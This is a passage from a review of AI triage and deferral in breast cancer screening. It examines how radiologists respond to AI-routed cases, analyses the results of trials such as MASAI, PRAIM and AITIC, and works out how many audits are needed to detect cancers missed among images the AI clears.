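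The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six, so most of these tumours were not too faint for an expert to see. False alarms also rose in the laboratory, from 20% to 27% of the healthy women, though this difference could be due to chance.

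The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than how common cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that recalling a woman would have no consequences, which may have made them more willing to recall. Evans and colleagues point out that no experiment could easily separate these influences. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with a realistic mix would need thousands of normal mammograms. They also argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The study is good evidence that radiologists miss visible cancers in routine work, but weaker evidence that they miss them because cancer is rare.

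A router raises the share of women with cancer among the cases the radiologist reads, so it might reduce these misses. But in breast screening, the rise is small compared with the one in the experiment. In the earlier example, where the AI left the radiologist 370 of 1,000 examinations, the share rose only from 0.6% to about 1.6%. Evans and colleagues thought that raising the share from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to affect their readers, and this rise may not have much effect either. To reach 10% while still deferring all six women with cancer, the router could defer only 60 women in total.

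The benefit would probably come with more false alarms. Evans and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues in which the share of diseased cases did not change how well readers separated sick from healthy patients. That suggests a higher share mainly makes readers more willing to call a finding suspicious. If the full difference between the clinic and the laboratory applied to the 370 deferred women, radiologists would find about one more cancer and recall about 25 more healthy women. A real router would probably change both numbers much less.

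The galaxy and mammography results may both have arisen because people adjusted their answers to the mix of cases they expected. The galaxy participants had no information about the mix and may have assumed an even split. The radiologists had learned that cancer is rare and perhaps demanded more evidence for it. If so, clinicians' beliefs about the deferred cases matter as well as the cases themselves. A radiologist who wrongly thinks that the router sends her mostly cancers might recall too many healthy women.

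### Knowing that the AI has deferred

Patrick Hemmer and colleagues tested in 2023 how people respond when an AI delegates work to them. Pesenti and colleagues report that people who worked on the delegated items were more satisfied with the task, and more confident in their ability to do it, than people who worked on randomly chosen items. According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), performance also improved, whether or not people knew about the delegation.

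This is a good sign for morale, since specialists might resent getting only the cases a machine could not handle. The improvement in performance is harder to interpret. A good router sends people the items they judge well, so they should do better on those than on random items even if the routing doesn't change how they judge.

A cleaner test varies what people know about the same deferred cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which volunteers sort by whether they show animals. The router deferred the 1% of images on which the AI was least reliable. The researchers showed 80 of these to 198 people recruited online, and each person saw 20 images with each of four messages. The messages included the fact that the AI had deferred, its prediction, both or neither.

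| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Participant told that the AI deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by about three points, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and looked harder. Measuring how long people spent on each image might have helped to test this, but Bondi and colleagues did not do so. Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy by about two points. Seeing the prediction without any mention of deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so there were fewer answers that its correct predictions could improve.

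These results favour telling people that a case is deferred and hiding the prediction, but only for images like these. The researchers chose the 80 images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, which made its predictions useless on average. They say the pattern probably won't hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti images also took the test. Both did better when they knew about the deferral, but their other results differed somewhat from those of the other participants.

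The experiment also shows why a person's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. The volunteers who originally labelled the photographs each agreed with the consensus about 96% of the time. On the deferred images, the new participants were right only about 60% of the time, and they did no better than chance where the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the images the router deferred. At that proportion, people who did not see its prediction would have been right on about 60%, so asking them would have raised accuracy by roughly two percentage points on 1% of the images.

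Clinicians responded differently in a larger experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians in nine American states how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, described in written cases based on real records. A patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. Each clinician handled three cases without AI, then six with it. In those six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions most likely to mislead.

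The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so about 89% of the hidden ones were wrong. The table covers only treatment decisions about conditions where the AI's prediction was hidden or would have been hidden.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
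| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions removed the excess of unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians assumed a patient did not have a condition when the AI showed no prediction for it, although all had ticked a statement that deferral did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the group that had used such tools also included more physicians and older clinicians.

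The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or familiarity with the survey could have contributed to the difference. The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem because clinicians were randomly assigned to them. There, deferral made no difference to missed treatments (42% against 41%) but reduced unneeded treatments.

The AI in this study deferred on some conditions while giving its opinion on others. A radiologist who receives a whole deferred mammogram with no AI output has no partial set of opinions to interpret, so she may respond more like the Serengeti participants. But a router that decides about each finding separately, as Sun and colleagues proposed for chest X-rays, would put her in much the same position as the clinicians in this study.

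Most theory leaves out such reactions. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) note that many models of human-AI collaboration assume that the way an AI presents its advice doesn't affect a person's answer. Their method uses records of people working with an AI to estimate how different ways of presenting its output would change the results. The system then chooses both whether to defer and what to show.

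### Assisting radiologists or dividing the cases

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists combine an AI's prediction correctly with their own judgment. If they did, the obvious policy would be to show them the prediction in every deferred case. The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with the AI's predictions and some without, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some read the same patient's X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The average view of five experienced chest specialists served as the right answer.

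The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. The best possible combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have reached 0.88. When radiologists were shown the prediction, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

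The average conceals two opposite effects. The prediction helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and it made radiologists worse when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how a radiologist revises her estimate:

new log odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (her original log odds)

Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the amount by which its prediction should shift the log odds. A radiologist who combined the two sources perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1 and would count only evidence that she had not already used. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the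 AI had examined the same X-ray.

Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and the radiologist has noticed a faint shadow but still puts the probability at 10%. The AI has detected the same shadow and gives a probability of 40%. In the fitted model, her estimate rises to about 19%, because 40% is well above the usual rate. But she had already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's prediction may contain no new information for her. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

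Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide the cases, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. For most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. Showing a radiologist the prediction was rarely best, though it would be best more often if radiologists learned to use the predictions properly. This makes it more surprising that Sun and colleagues, who used data from the same experiment, gained so much by letting their router also assign cases to radiologists assisted by the AI.

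The experiment supports deferral only indirectly. The researchers chose each radiologist's cases at random and calculated the best division afterwards, so no radiologist received a set of cases that a router had selected. The calculation therefore depends on the same assumption as the replays of past cases.

In the fact-checking study *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues calculated designs and then tested them. In the first round, online participants saw the AI's probability that a statement was true and then judged the statement themselves. The researchers used these judgments to estimate V(x), the chance that a person decides correctly when the AI puts the probability of "true" at x. If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, its own chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The system should let the AI decide wherever that chance is higher than V(x).

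The method assumes that V(x) stays the same whichever policy the system follows. A person who sees an AI probability of 60% should be equally accurate whether the system also sends her the easy statements or keeps them. The second round tested this assumption with five policies. The preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under each condition. For all five policies, the accuracy predicted from the first round was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy.

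That result is the best evidence among these experiments that measurements from one arrangement can predict people's performance in another. The participants were members of the public checking facts, though, and judgments of mammograms may depend more on what the reader has just seen. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, the arrangement worked about equally well whether or not people saw the AI's prediction, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work.

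The best division also depends on how good the AI is. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, assuming that people's accuracy at each AI probability stayed the same. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

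## Prospective trials in breast screening

Prospective trials run the AI on women as they attend screening, so they can capture what replays leave out, such as how radiologists behave once the AI is in use. For years such trials were rare. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies published by January 2024 and classed only two as prospective. More trials have reported results since then, and they differ most in how much human reading they remove.

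| Study | Women | Readers if the AI rates the risk low | Readers for the rest | Human readings, compared with double reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, Scotland | 10,889 | two | two, and a further review if only the AI is suspicious | 6% more |
| PRAIM, Germany | 461,818 | two | two | no change |
| MASAI, Sweden | 105,915 | one | one or two | 44% fewer |
| AITIC, Spain | 31,301 | none | two | 63.6% fewer |

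Coverage was therefore zero in every trial except AITIC.

### Two readers for every image

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, which added an AI to the normal screening service in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and the programme reviewed it again only if the readers had decided against a recall and the AI recommended one. The programme did this for 1,345 women, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading.

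The trial also had problems that a replay of stored images would not reveal. A software error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. The AI could not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. This did no harm in Aberdeen because people were reading every examination. In a deferral system, radiologists would have to read all of these examinations at short notice, so a programme cannot plan its staffing on the router's coverage alone.

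PRAIM tested a later version of the Vara system that Leibig and colleagues had evaluated on past cases. The primary paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), has co-authors from Vara and covers 12 German screening sites. The AI put a "normal" tag in the worklist beside examinations it classified as clearly unsuspicious, which made up 59% of those in the AI group. It also alerted radiologists if they cleared an examination it had classified as highly suspicious, which was the safety net Leibig and colleagues had planned.

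Two radiologists still read every examination independently, including those with the "normal" tag. They spent less time on these, with a median of 16 seconds per reading, compared with 30 seconds when the AI gave no opinion.

Radiologists in PRAIM rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw (1,156 of 2,233), whereas Leibig and colleagues had assumed in their replay that radiologists would accept every alert. The accepted alerts in PRAIM led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the rejected alerts were correct, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

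The AI group had an estimated detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and a slightly lower recall rate. These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it to get through the "normal" examinations before switching to their usual software for the harder ones. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4). Eisemann and colleagues checked their adjustment in several ways, including a placebo analysis that correctly found almost no effect. The gain in detection is probably real, but a randomised trial would give better evidence about recalls.

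PRAIM also has data on cancers in examinations that the AI rated normal. The AI scored all the images, including those that both radiologists read without it. When neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI rated normal, or about 1 in 4,300. When at least one of them used it, they found 20 among 154,891, or about 1 in 7,700. The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to overlook some cancers. But they recalled women with "normal" ratings slightly more often when using the viewer (1.2% against 1.1%), which would be unexpected if they were looking less carefully. With so few cancers and no randomisation, the difference in detection is a reason to investigate but does not establish that the tag caused radiologists to miss cancers.

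Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations rated normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers found in those examinations, 1.2% of its total. That share may underestimate what the AI misses, because the radiologists who found those cancers could often see the AI's normal tag. The corresponding share in the control group was 2.1%, or 25 cancers.

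### One reader instead of two

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, removed one of the two readers for most women. Its software, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues, one radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9 and two read each one scored 10, and they could see the AI's marks on the image only for scores of 8 to 10. If a tenth of all examinations score 10, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction in the trial was 44%.

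MASAI is especially valuable because its main outcome was interval cancers. Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, so a difference in interval cancer rates would be good evidence of a difference in what screening missed. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the final rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly met the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The interval includes increases of up to 18%, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction that news reports often describe.

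Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5% (statistically significant). Most of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

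The AI-supported group therefore had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 between that screen and the next. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screen, and treating them earlier may help, but others may never have caused harm. The same position paper takes a favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

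MASAI is strong evidence that, in programmes that now use double reading, one radiologist with this software can safely replace two for most women, but not that the software can replace both radiologists.

### AI as the second reader

A programme can also reduce radiologists' readings by using AI as the second reader. ScreenTrustCAD tested this in 55,581 women in Sweden. In the trial, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

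Britain began a much larger trial, EDITH, on 23 November 2026. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* (2025) reported that it would test five AI products at 30 sites. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three randomised groups: one in which AI replaces the second reader, one in which AI is used for triage, and one with standard double reading. At least one radiologist will read each image during the trial, according to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Xinhua, 2026).

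Using the AI as a second reader saves less work than letting it clear images alone, but every woman still gets an independent human opinion. If the AI and the human reader disagree, a person can decide which is right. The programme also builds a record of cases where the AI and the radiologists disagree, including images that the AI classifies as normal.

### No reader for low-risk images

AITIC, which ran in Córdoba from March 2022 to January 2024, went further than the other trials. It used the same version of Transpara as MASAI (1.7) but handled the scores very differently.

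| Transpara score | MASAI | AITIC's AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one radiologist, without AI marks | no radiologist |
| 8–9 | one radiologist, with AI marks | two radiologists, with AI support |
| 10 | two radiologists, with AI marks | two radiologists, with AI support |

The AI strategy cleared 19,917 of the 31,301 examinations without a reader, a coverage of 63.6%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main results:

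| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Healthy women recalled, as a share of all women | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

Detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4) and the recall rate by 14.8% (9.0 to 20.6), according to the abstract of the trial paper, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). The trial allowed the recall rate to rise by at most 5%, so the AI strategy clearly failed this test, although AuntMinnie reported that it had passed.

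The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women than standard reading and found 30 more cancers. That is about one additional cancer for every seven additional recalls, nearly the same ratio as under standard reading. Many programmes would accept this trade-off. The increase in recalls might also be smaller in countries with consensus meetings, where radiologists could discard some of the weaker suspicions before contacting the patient. Córdoba has no consensus meeting. Elías-Cabot and colleagues explain in their earlier study of the same programme that either radiologist can recall a woman without the other's agreement.

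### How the paired design works

AITIC applied both strategies to every woman's images instead of dividing the women into two groups. Two radiologists read the images without AI, as usual, while the AI strategy ran in parallel, so no woman depended on the AI alone, even if it cleared her images. The 63.6% reduction in readings is what a clinic would achieve by using only the AI strategy. During the trial, the two strategies together required 85,370 readings, more than a third above the usual number.

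Suppose a woman has a small tumour and her examination scores 5, so the AI strategy classifies it as normal. One of the unaided radiologists notices the tumour and recalls her, and a biopsy confirms cancer. The trial records a cancer that only standard reading found. Suppose another woman's examination scores 9, and both unaided radiologists consider it normal, but a radiologist with AI support recalls her. If she has cancer, the trial records a cancer that only the AI strategy found.

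This paired design compares each woman with herself, so most differences between women cancel out and the trial can be much smaller than one like MASAI. The researchers calculated that they needed about 27,000 women. The result depends on the cancers that only one strategy found. The AI strategy alone found 54 and standard reading alone found 24, a split too uneven to be plausibly due to chance.

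AITIC cannot compare the two strategies on interval cancers, because every participant was screened with both. Standard reading caught the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. In a clinic that used only the AI strategy, those cancers would have stayed undiagnosed, and some would have caused symptoms before the next screen. Likewise, the AI strategy caught the 54 that standard reading missed. Both strategies missed any interval cancer that did develop in the trial, so these cancers cannot be used to judge which strategy is safer. Following the participants for longer would not solve this. It would take a randomised trial in which nobody reads the low-risk images of one group.

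The trial's design may also have affected the radiologists' behaviour. Its registration, as copied in Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, lists the trial as open-label, meaning that nobody concealed the arrangement. Radiologists who worked with the AI could therefore know that two colleagues were reading the same images without it. They might have been more or less careful if nobody else had been checking.

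### Where AITIC's gain came from

Clearing images without a radiologist reading them could only reduce the number of cancers the AI strategy found, by missing some that radiologists would have caught. Readers can use the published counts to calculate this loss separately from the gain on the deferred cases.

Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in images that the AI had cleared as low-risk. The other 13 were in deferred examinations, where two radiologists with AI support had failed to recall the woman. Among the 11,384 deferred examinations, standard reading found 187 cancers and AI-supported reading found 228, a gain of 41. The 11 cancers missed in the cleared images reduce the net gain to 30. If radiologists had read the low-risk images in the usual way and used the AI only for the others, they would have found those 11 as well, for a total of 239.

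It is less clear why radiologists found so many more cancers in the deferred examinations, where they recalled about 15% of the women. They could see the AI's marks, and they knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases. Cancer was also more common among the women whose images they read. About 2.1% of the deferred women had a cancer that one of the strategies found, compared with 0.8% of all the women. Each of these three factors could have made the radiologists more likely to recall women, but the trial changed them all at once and cannot separate their effects. It does show that radiologists can perform well in a real programme when they read only the cases an AI selects, at least with the AI's support.

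### The cancers among the cleared images

Eleven cancers in 19,917 cleared examinations is about 1 in 1,800. They made up 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that only one of the two unaided radiologists had noticed the cancer in 91% of these cases, which must be ten of the 11. Most of these cancers were therefore probably hard to see.

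The company also compares the 11 cancers missed with the AI to the 54 missed without it. This is unfair to standard reading because the figure of 11 excludes the 13 cancers that AI-supported radiologists missed. With those included, the AI strategy missed 24 cancers, still fewer than the 54 missed with standard reading.

The two unaided radiologists needed 39,834 readings of the low-risk images to find the 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. In the deferred examinations, AI-supported radiologists found one cancer for every 100 readings. De Vries and colleagues cite an average of 59 seconds per reading. At that rate, each cancer in the low-risk images would have taken about 59 hours to find, though normal images probably take less time than average. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read these images and might have found about six of the 11 cancers with half the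 work, since all but one were noticed by only one of the two readers.

Whether this is a good use of radiologists' time depends on what else they could do with it. A programme with a long waiting list might save more lives by using the same hours to examine recalled women sooner. A programme with enough staff has less reason to forgo detecting the 11 cancers.

The cleared images probably contained more cancers than the trial counted, because it could count only those that an unaided radiologist had noticed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* analysed past cases using an AI that also scores examinations from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 included only 26 of the 949 cancers that screening had found (3%), but 109 of the 305 interval cancers (36%), which a count like the trial's would leave out. Double reading had also missed those 109, and some may not have been visible, so they are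 not a reason to prefer double reading to the AI. But they make the label "low-risk" less reassuring than a count of 11 in 19,917 suggests.

### Mammography and tomosynthesis

AITIC's results were quite different for the two kinds of imaging it used. In the trial, 17,333 women had an ordinary digital mammogram and 13,968 had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices.

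| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in human readings | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Change in cancers found | +1.6 per 1,000 | about the same |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | about the same |
| Cancers among the cleared images | 2 | 9 |

Ordinary mammography accounted for nearly all of the additional cancers, about 28 of the 30, and nearly all of the additional recalls. For tomosynthesis, the AI strategy cut the number of readings by two-thirds. The AI cleared nine women whose cancers radiologists had found, but AI-supported reading found enough other cancers to keep the detection rate stable.

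The cleared tomosynthesis images contained about one known cancer per 1,000, compared with about one per 5,400 for mammography. A simulation by other researchers also suggests that clearing tomosynthesis images would miss some cancers. This Swedish study, which Sossavi and colleagues include, used 14,772 past tomosynthesis examinations. The same version of Transpara would have cleared about half of them, and detection would have fallen from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a loss of about six cancers.

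This does not necessarily mean that the AI is worse at tomosynthesis. The slices help radiologists see tumours that normal tissue would hide in a flat image. On ordinary mammograms, the AI and the radiologists may have missed the same tumours, so nobody would have counted them. Either way, radiologists added more to the AI's judgment on low-risk tomosynthesis images than on low-risk mammograms, so a programme that uses tomosynthesis should be more cautious about leaving low-risk images unread.

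AITIC also took place at one hospital, with equipment from one manufacturer and one version of one AI. When the results appeared in March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical noted that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covered using Transpara without a radiologist. The researchers called for continuous monitoring of the AI before any clinic adopts the strategy, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. A clinic that adopted it would no longer have the parallel readings that revealed the 11 cancers.

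### Risk triage is not learned deferral

MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC all tested risk triage, in which the AI scores how suspicious an image is and fixed cut-offs on that score determine what happens next. In PRAIM, the developers used past data to set the cut-offs so that about 60% of examinations would get the "normal" tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. Sossavi and colleagues found that all but one of the studies in their review used either the manufacturer's standard cut-off or one the researchers had fixed beforehand. These systems do not learn which cases radiologists read better than the model does.

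AITIC's results show the drawback of this. The trial used the same cut-off for both kinds of imaging, but having two radiologists read another 1,000 low-risk examinations would have found about one cancer in tomosynthesis and about 0.2 in mammography. A router that had learned this difference would have deferred more tomosynthesis images and perhaps fewer mammograms. Eleven cancers are far too few to train such a router, but a larger paired trial could supply suitable data. It would record the AI's score and two independent human readings for every woman, and biopsy results for many of the women recalled by either strategy. It would still not show whether the women cleared by both strategies had cancer.

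Risk triage may do nearly as well as learned routing in practice. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past British mammograms, it did hardly any better than a simple search for two good thresholds. If radiologists' advantage over the AI is smallest where the score is lowest, a fixed cut-off will make nearly the same choices as a learned router that receives only the score. A router that also receives the image, or the identity of the radiologist on duty, has more room to improve on the cut-off.

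A software update can also change which cases a fixed cut-off selects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI on the same kind of past data. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. With the same cut-off, a rule like MASAI's would send more of these women to two readers after the update. A learned router would have the same problem and would probably need retraining.

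None of these trials tested a learned router, so their good results may not apply to one. In AITIC, the AI decided alone only when the score was low, and radiologists read every suspicious image. A learned router could also let the AI decide a suspicious or difficult case alone if it predicted from its records that the radiologist would do even worse, as in Madras and colleagues' hypothetical example of pigment-free melanomas. That may be the right choice for reducing errors, but the AI would then decide alone on the kind of patient whom these trials always sent to a person.

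## Finding errors in the cases no person reads

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. AI triage would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. Once a hospital adopts AI triage and nobody reads the images that the AI clears, it can no longer collect the kind of evidence that justified the triage. If the AI confidently clears a woman who has cancer, the error stays hidden until she falls ill or attends her next screen.

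### Selective labels

Statisticians call this a selective labels problem because whether anyone learns the true outcome of a case depends on an earlier decision about it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases him. Judges also use information that the records do not contain, so released defendants may be a poor guide to how detained defendants with the same records would have behaved.

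A router avoids part of this problem because it selects cases using recorded data, such as the AI's score, but it makes another part worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives precise estimates under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded data, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every type of case must have some chance of selection. A fixed router breaks the second condition because it never sends a human any image that scores below the threshold. Any estimate for such images has to extrapolate from the deferred ones.

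The same gap affects retraining. A model that learns only from cases with known outcomes has to extrapolate to the rest, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the result may be wrong. Developers of a deferral system get many new readings of difficult images but almost no readings of the images the system closes. If they label every closed image "normal", each missed cancer will enter the training data as normal, and the next version will learn to repeat the error.

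### When the scanner or the patients change

An AI's accuracy can fall after a hospital installs it. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, list changes in the patient population, imaging equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as possible causes. In a deferral system, most of the resulting errors can occur among the cases the AI keeps, which no person reads.

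Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and the AI closes 60,000 of the examinations. The mammograms show 600 cancers. The programme then buys new scanners, whose smoother images push the scores of 30 more cancers below the threshold. These figures are invented, but the starting error rate is close to the one in AITIC's cleared images.

| | Old scanners | New scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among the closed examinations | 30 (0.5 per 1,000) | 60 (1.0 per 1,000) |
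| Cancers among the deferred examinations | 570 (14.3 per 1,000) | 540 (13.5 per 1,000) |

The number of missed cancers doubles, while the number that reach a radiologist falls by only 5%. The number reaching a radiologist would often change by 30 or more from one year to the next by chance alone, so radiologists would have little reason to suspect a fault from their own work.

A programme can also monitor the AI's scores and the share of examinations it closes, neither of which requires human readings. This should reveal a change that affects most images, such as the one that required recalibration in the National Health Service study. It would not reveal the change considered here, because the 30 cancers are only 0.03% of all examinations.

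The AI's own confidence may not give a warning either. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by changed circumstances, and tested both on film recommendations. When the test data came from a later period than the training data, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings worked no better than abstaining at random. With either method, a stricter threshold made the accepted predictions less accurate at three points. Measures that used the age of the data or the disagreement between several models reduced the number of such points to one or two. A large archive of images from the old scanners could create the same false confidence.

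### How many audits it takes

The direct way to find these errors is a random audit, in which radiologists read a sample of the cases the AI kept. Nash and colleagues recommend this for chest X-rays because the usual check, comparing two radiologists' reports, is impossible when no radiologist has written a report. Serious errors are rare, so the sample has to be large.

If the AI misses a cancer in a share p of the cases it closes, the chance that n random audits contain no missed cancer is

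(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, or about 3. After n clean audits, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n. To rule out a rate of 0.5 per 1,000, the programme needs 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 audits with no missed cancers.

Even a good system will often fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.25 per 1,000, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 6,000 audits will find no missed cancers. If they find one, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of audits, and the programme needs about 9,500 audits in total to rule out a rate of 0.5 per 1,000.

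Detecting a rise takes more audits still. Suppose the programme knows that the rate has been 0.5 per 1,000 (p₀) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1 per 1,000 (p₁), using a one-sided 5% test. The usual approximation is

n = [ 1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The number 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With these rates, the formula becomes

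n = (0.0368 + 0.0266)² / 0.0005² ≈ 16,000

In 16,000 audits, the programme should expect 8 missed cancers at the old rate and 16 at the new one. An alarm set at 13 missed cancers would detect the rise 81% of the time and go off falsely about 6% of the time. The false-alarm rate can't be exactly 5% because missed cancers come in whole numbers.

These sums assume that the auditors find every cancer the AI missed, which they won't. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work, where about 1% of cases had cancer. The rate among closed examinations would be closer to 0.05%, so auditors might miss more. The cancers may also be hard to see. In AITIC, nearly every cancer in the cleared images had been noticed by only one of two radiologists. A single auditor might therefore find about half of these cancers, which would double the number of audits required.

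| Aim | Audits if readers find every cancer | Audits if readers find half |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out 0.5 per 1,000, with no cancer found | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Rule out 0.5 per 1,000, with one cancer found | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| Detect a rise from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Detect the same rise when an earlier audit supplies the old rate | 37,000 in each period | 74,000 in each period |

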